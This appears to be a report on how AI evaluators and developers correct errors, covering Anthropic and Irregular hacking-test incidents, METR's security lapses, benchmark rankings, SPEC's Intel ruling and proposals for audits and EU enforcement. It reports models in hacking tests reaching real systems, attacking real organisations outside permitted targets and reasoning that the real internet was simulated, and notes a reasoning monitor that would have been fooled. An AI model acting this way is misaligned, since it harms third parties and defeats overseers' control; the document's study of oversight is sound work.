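Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements:

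| What went wrong | What Anthropic now asks of evaluators |
|---|---|
| Neither company checked carefully that the environment was sealed | Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation |
| The prompt falsely told the model that it had no internet access | Tell the model not to use the internet |
| The prompt set no limits on where the model could search | State the permitted targets, actions and networks |
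| Some models could not reach the intended target and looked elsewhere | Confirm that the task is solvable |
| Nobody stopped the runs while they were happening | Monitor each run live, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds |

This simple change to the prompt is useful because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody accidentally leaves the connection open. A model that instead believes it has no internet access may mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

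Live monitoring is necessary because the failures were so rare. For most evaluations, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. If a reviewer reads a random 1% of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the six is:

1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%

Reading 10% of the runs would raise the chance to 47%. An automated monitor can read them all, but it also has to recognise the problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitors flag most legitimate activity in a hacking test as suspicious. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. It also found that another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

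Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame the incidents on this schedule, but an evaluator with so little time may be tempted to skip checks, as a video channel may be when its next upload is due.

### Anthropic's second account

Anthropic's first account was incomplete because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed some. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review more closely, and the review found no other cases as serious.

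Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly with the test rather than the models' behaviour. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal states. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It acknowledged that Claude's statements had not been enough to support its earlier firm conclusions about what the models believed.

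Publishing early was still reasonable, because other developers needed to check their own tests. But news reports such as *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) had already repeated the first count and explanation, and some of their readers will never see the later version. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by giving the facts in July and waiting to discuss the models' motives.

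Irregular corrected itself less clearly. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* criticizes the company for not giving a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and objected that the company gave no dates and named no one responsible for the improvements.

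Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Readers can see this conflict only because both companies published accounts. Irregular had reason to be cautious because the incidents involved its customers, and it waited for them to comment publicly before publishing. That explains the delay better than the missing count. The Record also appears to have made a mistake. It reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the affected parties, but Irregular says in the current version of its post that they were notified.

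UK AISI was more precise about a separate incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given models internet access. It reported that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Its security team contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it on 28 July, but according to OpenAI, the evaluation had started three days earlier. Because the dates are public, readers can criticise how long UK AISI took to notice.

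### METR's stolen credits

Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. In March, thieves stole one of METR's keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits in the three weeks before METR noticed. A METR researcher had put a program containing the key on a personal server, and a flaw in the program turned off its login check. METR (2026) explained the delay in August.

METR missed the theft partly because its own tests use so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and spending had no natural limit. Donated credits also raise questions about an evaluator's independence.

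METR made another mistake in May, when it left a way to reach a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had included some sensitive model outputs by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid them a reward. METR had already taken the service offline after a warning about hackers, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. It believes the hackers never found the flaw either.

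Since then METR has added spending alerts, hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and clarified its rules on keeping METR data and keys on personal machines. It showed the account to several AI companies before publishing and made minor wording changes at their request. The account still includes the cost, the causes and the reasons for the delay, all of which might make a developer hesitate to share secrets with METR. An evaluator that leaked a developer's secrets could not get them back, whereas Linus Tech Tips could at least pay Billet Labs for its lost prototype.

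### A tie that depended on the test

Some results are misleading even when there was no accident. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

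*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather background information and use tools. In the October round, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

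A single index can also hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, so a programmer who relied on the overall ranking would have picked the lower-scoring model for programming.

The choice of weights can decide who comes first. Here are two invented models with different strengths:

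| | Maths | Programming | Equal weights | 70% maths, 30% programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71.5 |

Model B wins with equal weights, and Model A wins if maths counts for more than 60%. Both rankings are correct, but they suit different readers.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Their result is compatible with Epoch AI's because the two groups tested different work. Epoch AI's graders also judged by their own organisation's standards, which may not suit a law firm or a hospital.

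Anyone who publishes a single ranking should therefore show the scores for each subject beside it and explain how the weights were chosen. Close scores should count as ties. Sometimes even one model's result needs more than one number, as when METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also set a good example by checking its own ranking with a hand-graded test and publishing the result, which makes the ranking look less useful.

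### Correction practices and secrecy

Hardware reviewers and AI evaluators correct themselves in similar ways, but secrecy limits some of these much more than others:

| Practice | Hardware example | AI example | What secrecy prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error log | Notes under Linus Tech Tips videos | Anthropic's dated correction to its July account | Details of errors that involve confidential facts |
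| Versioned results | Separate tables for old tests at Tom's Hardware | METR's dated reviews | Very little |
| Released data | Frame rates and test set-ups | One transcript from Anthropic's incidents | Publication of much of the evidence |
| Replication by rivals | Tests of the same graphics card | Tests of a released model | Most replication before release |

An error log is most useful when it gives both the old claim and the new one, because readers can then judge how serious the mistake was. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 Risk Report, which had described the risk from its models as very low. The company later found that it had overlooked the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, and changed its assessment of that period to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Neither rating reveals a secret, so confidentiality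 doesn't justify hiding this kind of correction.

Evaluators can also keep old versions while respecting confidentiality. In March METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Each review has an appendix on how the two differ. METR also promised to publish another update if later changes to Anthropic's report materially affected its opinion. Dated versions let readers tell whether METR changed its mind or Anthropic changed the report.

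Releasing data is much harder. Anthropic has published a transcript from the most worrying of its four incidents, which together involved seven runs. In July it said it was withholding others to protect the organisations affected. That is a better reason than commercial secrecy, but outsiders still can't check most of Anthropic's analysis. Readers of METR's November assessment also can't check most of the key evidence, because Anthropic redacted it, though METR's table of what it could and could not discuss shows them where an error might be.

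Developers can sometimes correct an evaluator because they know facts that outsiders don't. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to clearer wording and a better method without changing any conclusion. But the veto could also have stopped METR from publishing a criticism or correcting a review that had been too kind. Hardware vendors also point out mistakes before a review appears, but they normally can't block it.

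Rival testers can repeat a test of a released AI model, though the developer may have changed the model since. For an unreleased model or a company's internal records, the best available substitute for rival testing is a second team with its own access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four hacking incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic had already found transcripts that its first search missed.

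## Can shared rules make vendors accept unfavourable results?

Anthropic could have refused to let METR investigate its hacking incidents. Refusing is harder for a company that has already agreed to common rules and lets somebody else decide whether it followed them. The server industry has such an arrangement in the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit that helps buyers compare products from members such as Intel and AMD. Several groups have written rules or guidance for AI evaluation since 2025, but most of these groups cannot enforce them.

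### How SPEC works

SPEC writes benchmarks and publishes the rules for running them, but leaves the testing to others, usually the companies that sell the computers. Its members review results before SPEC publishes them, so a company's competitors can object to anything they think breaks the rules.

In one typical result, the server maker xFusion was both sponsor and tester (SPEC, 2025). The test runs many copies of a program on a server at once. The score compares how much work the server does with how much an older reference machine does running one copy. xFusion ran 64 copies of a Perl-based program three times and scored 313, 314 and 316. Only the middle score counts, so a lucky run helps less than it did on Chatbot Arena, where developers could publish the best of many variants. A company could still repeat the whole session and submit the best one.

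The company must also disclose how it set up the machine. SPEC lists xFusion's compiler version, memory, firmware and cooling, and records that the server was set to use extra power to run faster. Competitors can copy these settings or complain about them. Huawei's phones also used extra power to score well, but Huawei didn't tell buyers, who couldn't use the setting in other apps.

### The Intel compiler

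In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to thousands of results for Intel processors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first put the count at more than 2,000, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* later put it at more than 2,600. The cause was Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run.

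ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reproduces the warning. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of "the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one benchmark program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats such as HTML. The optimization had "narrow applicability", so it would do little for other software.

The suite has 43 benchmarks, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, and the ruling concerned two versions of this one program. But the optimisation raised the overall integer score by about 4% in the test that runs many copies and 9% in the one that times a single copy, according to estimates from the website Phoronix cited in Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD*.

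Each overall score combines ten programs by multiplying their results together and taking the tenth root. If only one program ran faster, its own gain was the overall gain raised to the tenth power:

1.04¹⁰ = 1.48

1.09¹⁰ = 2.37

Xalancbmk would therefore have run about 48% faster in the first test and more than twice as fast in the second, while the other nine programs ran no faster. A buyer choosing between two servers a few per cent apart could have picked the slower one.

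ServeTheHome found signs of this in the published results. It compared an HPE server tested with the old compiler to a Dell server that had newer, faster Intel chips and was tested with a compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The Dell server was faster in nine of the ten programs but clearly slower in xalancbmk, the one SPEC had singled out. The servers differed in other ways too, but it is hard to think of a hardware difference that would slow only that program.

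One of ServeTheHome's readers suggested an innocent explanation, which the reader called conjecture. Xalancbmk is based on real software, so similar programs might contain the same patterns of code, and Intel might have removed the optimisation because it caused security problems. This explanation doesn't fit well with SPEC's finding that the compiler relied on knowledge of the benchmark's data as well as its code.

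SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. It left the old ones online with the warning attached, which is better than deleting them because buyers can see which past comparisons to distrust. But the warning came late. Anyone who bought a server in 2022 or 2023 had seen the inflated scores without it, and Intel had already dropped the optimisation from the compiler it used for its next generation of server chips. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the ruling to an internal SPEC audit, and ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had found the problem much earlier.

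Still, SPEC did not withdraw its ruling, whereas Futuremark withdrew its verdict on Nvidia within two weeks. SPEC probably had an easier job. It already had a published rule favouring widely useful optimisations, and Intel's competitors were members who had an interest in enforcing it. The ruling also did Intel little harm by 2024, because the affected chips were no longer its newest.

SPEC's rules can make a vendor give up a flattering score but not publish a poor one, because a company that dislikes its results can choose not to submit them.

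### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff helped write the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars the developer from organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, including its access.

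Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages but ignores most of what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest, while medical editors manage with a policy of about one page. The complaint about length is weak, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and this is harder to answer because no checklist item removes that reason.

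AEF-1 also binds evaluators, not the developers who would have to accept unfavourable results. The early adopters that the forum names, METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio, are all evaluators. A developer that restricts an evaluation breaks no promise of its own under AEF-1, though the evaluator can report the restriction and readers can trust the result less.

The forum asked developers for more in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and three of Transluce's leaders, who all signed in a personal capacity. Exactly eight weeks later, Transluce announced the terms it had accepted at OpenAI:

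| Subject | What the letter calls for | What Transluce accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access | As much as highly privileged employees have | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect a short list of critical interests | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | Nothing about internal-only models |
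| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Full findings go to a board committee, but disputes start with OpenAI's staff |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | No fee |

Transluce meets the forum's condition on payment, nearly meets the one on contact with the board, and falls well short on the other three. Accepting these terms was still sensible, because even they let Transluce see material that outsiders normally can't. But the forum's "minimum" proved negotiable even for Transluce, which chairs the forum.

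Minimum conditions work only if evaluators turn down worse offers together, which hardware reviewers failed to do with Nvidia's 2018 confidentiality agreement. The letter's signatories seem to understand this, as they write that such conditions should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced" and ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. SPEC doesn't need a rule like that because xFusion tests its own servers without needing anyone's permission.

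### What developers and governments have written

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which is the large developers' association, divides outside assessment into three kinds of work. Assessors can check the developer's tests and reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

Some of its advice is good. Repeating every test is expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. It lists independence of judgement among the features of effective assessment, and acknowledges that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

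Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. The Frontier Model Forum's document describes what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", which it says did not exist at the time. A member could therefore refuse all outside assessment without breaking any rule in the document.

Governments have concentrated on how to run the tests. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. It leaves out safeguard testing, most AI agent testing and the interpretation of results, and it has no section on independence or on getting access to models.

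A companion post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can. They should describe their purpose, methods, model settings and uncertainty, and disclose their relationship with the developer. They should hold back dangerous material and a large share of their test questions.

The advice on uncertainty can help readers recognise when a developer presents an inconclusive result as a favourable one. In the institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 85% on a test of dangerous knowledge. With the same result, it could report only the 83% and say that the model was below the threshold. A reader who sees the interval knows that the test can't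 establish this, and can ask the developer to run a longer one.

Like the network's guidance, the post gives evaluators advice but no rights. A developer can still refuse access to an evaluator who follows all of it.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues go furthest towards a system that could penalise someone. Brundage co-founded AVERI, an American nonprofit that wants auditing of the leading AI developers to become "effective and universal", as he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. His co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and one from UL Solutions, which owns 3DMark. Not all the co-authors endorse every claim.

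The proposal would give auditors access to a model's internals, training and computing use, and let them interview staff. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The public might see a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full one.

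Each audit would also carry one of four assurance levels, which show how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

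Readers could use such a scale to compare reports that now look alike. A reassuring report based mostly on the company's own documents would be visibly weaker than one whose auditors had checked the records themselves. Conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed, because a developer may alter a model within days of an audit.

To enforce all this, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could take away a careless auditor's accreditation. That power would not directly punish a developer that refused an audit, so they also propose that governments require audits before buying AI systems for sensitive work. SPEC also gets some of its influence from buyers, because server makers submit results that they expect customers to look for.

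The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Like the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, it would give evaluators a single powerful funder, but the clearinghouse could also revoke their accreditation.

Making audits more official before they are good enough is risky. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that has passed a weak audit can point to the certificate when something goes wrong. Published assurance levels would reduce this risk, provided customers and courts learned to read them.

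None of this is in force, so a developer that ignores the proposal today loses nothing. Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028.

### A criticism that led to changes

An unfavourable finding can have an effect without a rule to enforce it, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did. METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate, partly because Anthropic surveyed so few staff. It also cited its earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

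A small survey can miss an uncommon view completely. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all of them say no. If a fraction p of the staff would say yes, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵. That falls to 5% when p is about 18%, so the survey can't rule out that nearly a fifth of the staff disagree. With 100 researchers, the limit would be about 3%.

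The missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" mattered much less. In the example, removing one answer would raise the limit only from 18% to 19%.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI might speed research up a great deal before that point, and METR thought this could add to the danger. It asked Anthropic for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

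Anthropic prepared changes, and METR covered them in its second review. By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its own research, which is close to what METR had asked for. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, or Anthropic may have been planning it already.

The case shows that an outside reviewer can publicly reject a developer's reasoning and get the developer to work on it. But it was an easy test of Anthropic's tolerance. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. The model was already on sale, and Anthropic did not have to withdraw or delay anything. It would be harder for a developer to accept a finding that a model was too risky to release, especially with a competitor about to launch one.

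### Promises and powers

The companies' own leaders made the September 2026 promises of employee-like access. OpenAI also made promises under a White House accord that month, and cited them when it announced its pilots. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

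When Apollo ran into the access problem about two months later, it could complain in public, but Altman's promise gave it no right to demand more records.

The European Commission's powers do not depend on a developer's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or even to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it, and it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above:

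€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The Commission can fine a vendor just for refusing to give it access for an evaluation. So if a vendor offered an expert working for the Commission only one part of one model's training, the expert could do more than complain.

These powers have two limits. The Act protects trade secrets, so an unfavourable result may reach officials without reaching the public. It also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and may not cover one that a developer uses only for its own research. METR's and Apollo's embedded work is meant to examine such internal use, so the Commission can't simply replace them.

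The law could also give some force to technical guidance. The international network points out that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory that relies on a badly designed test would have to defend it to a regulator as well as to critics.

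The European Commission still needs people who can do the testing. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. Strict independence rules would exclude many of the most experienced people, because they have worked for or with the developers. Looser rules would bring the conflicts of interest around METR and Goodfire into a legal process, where a developer facing a large fine would have a strong reason to point them out.
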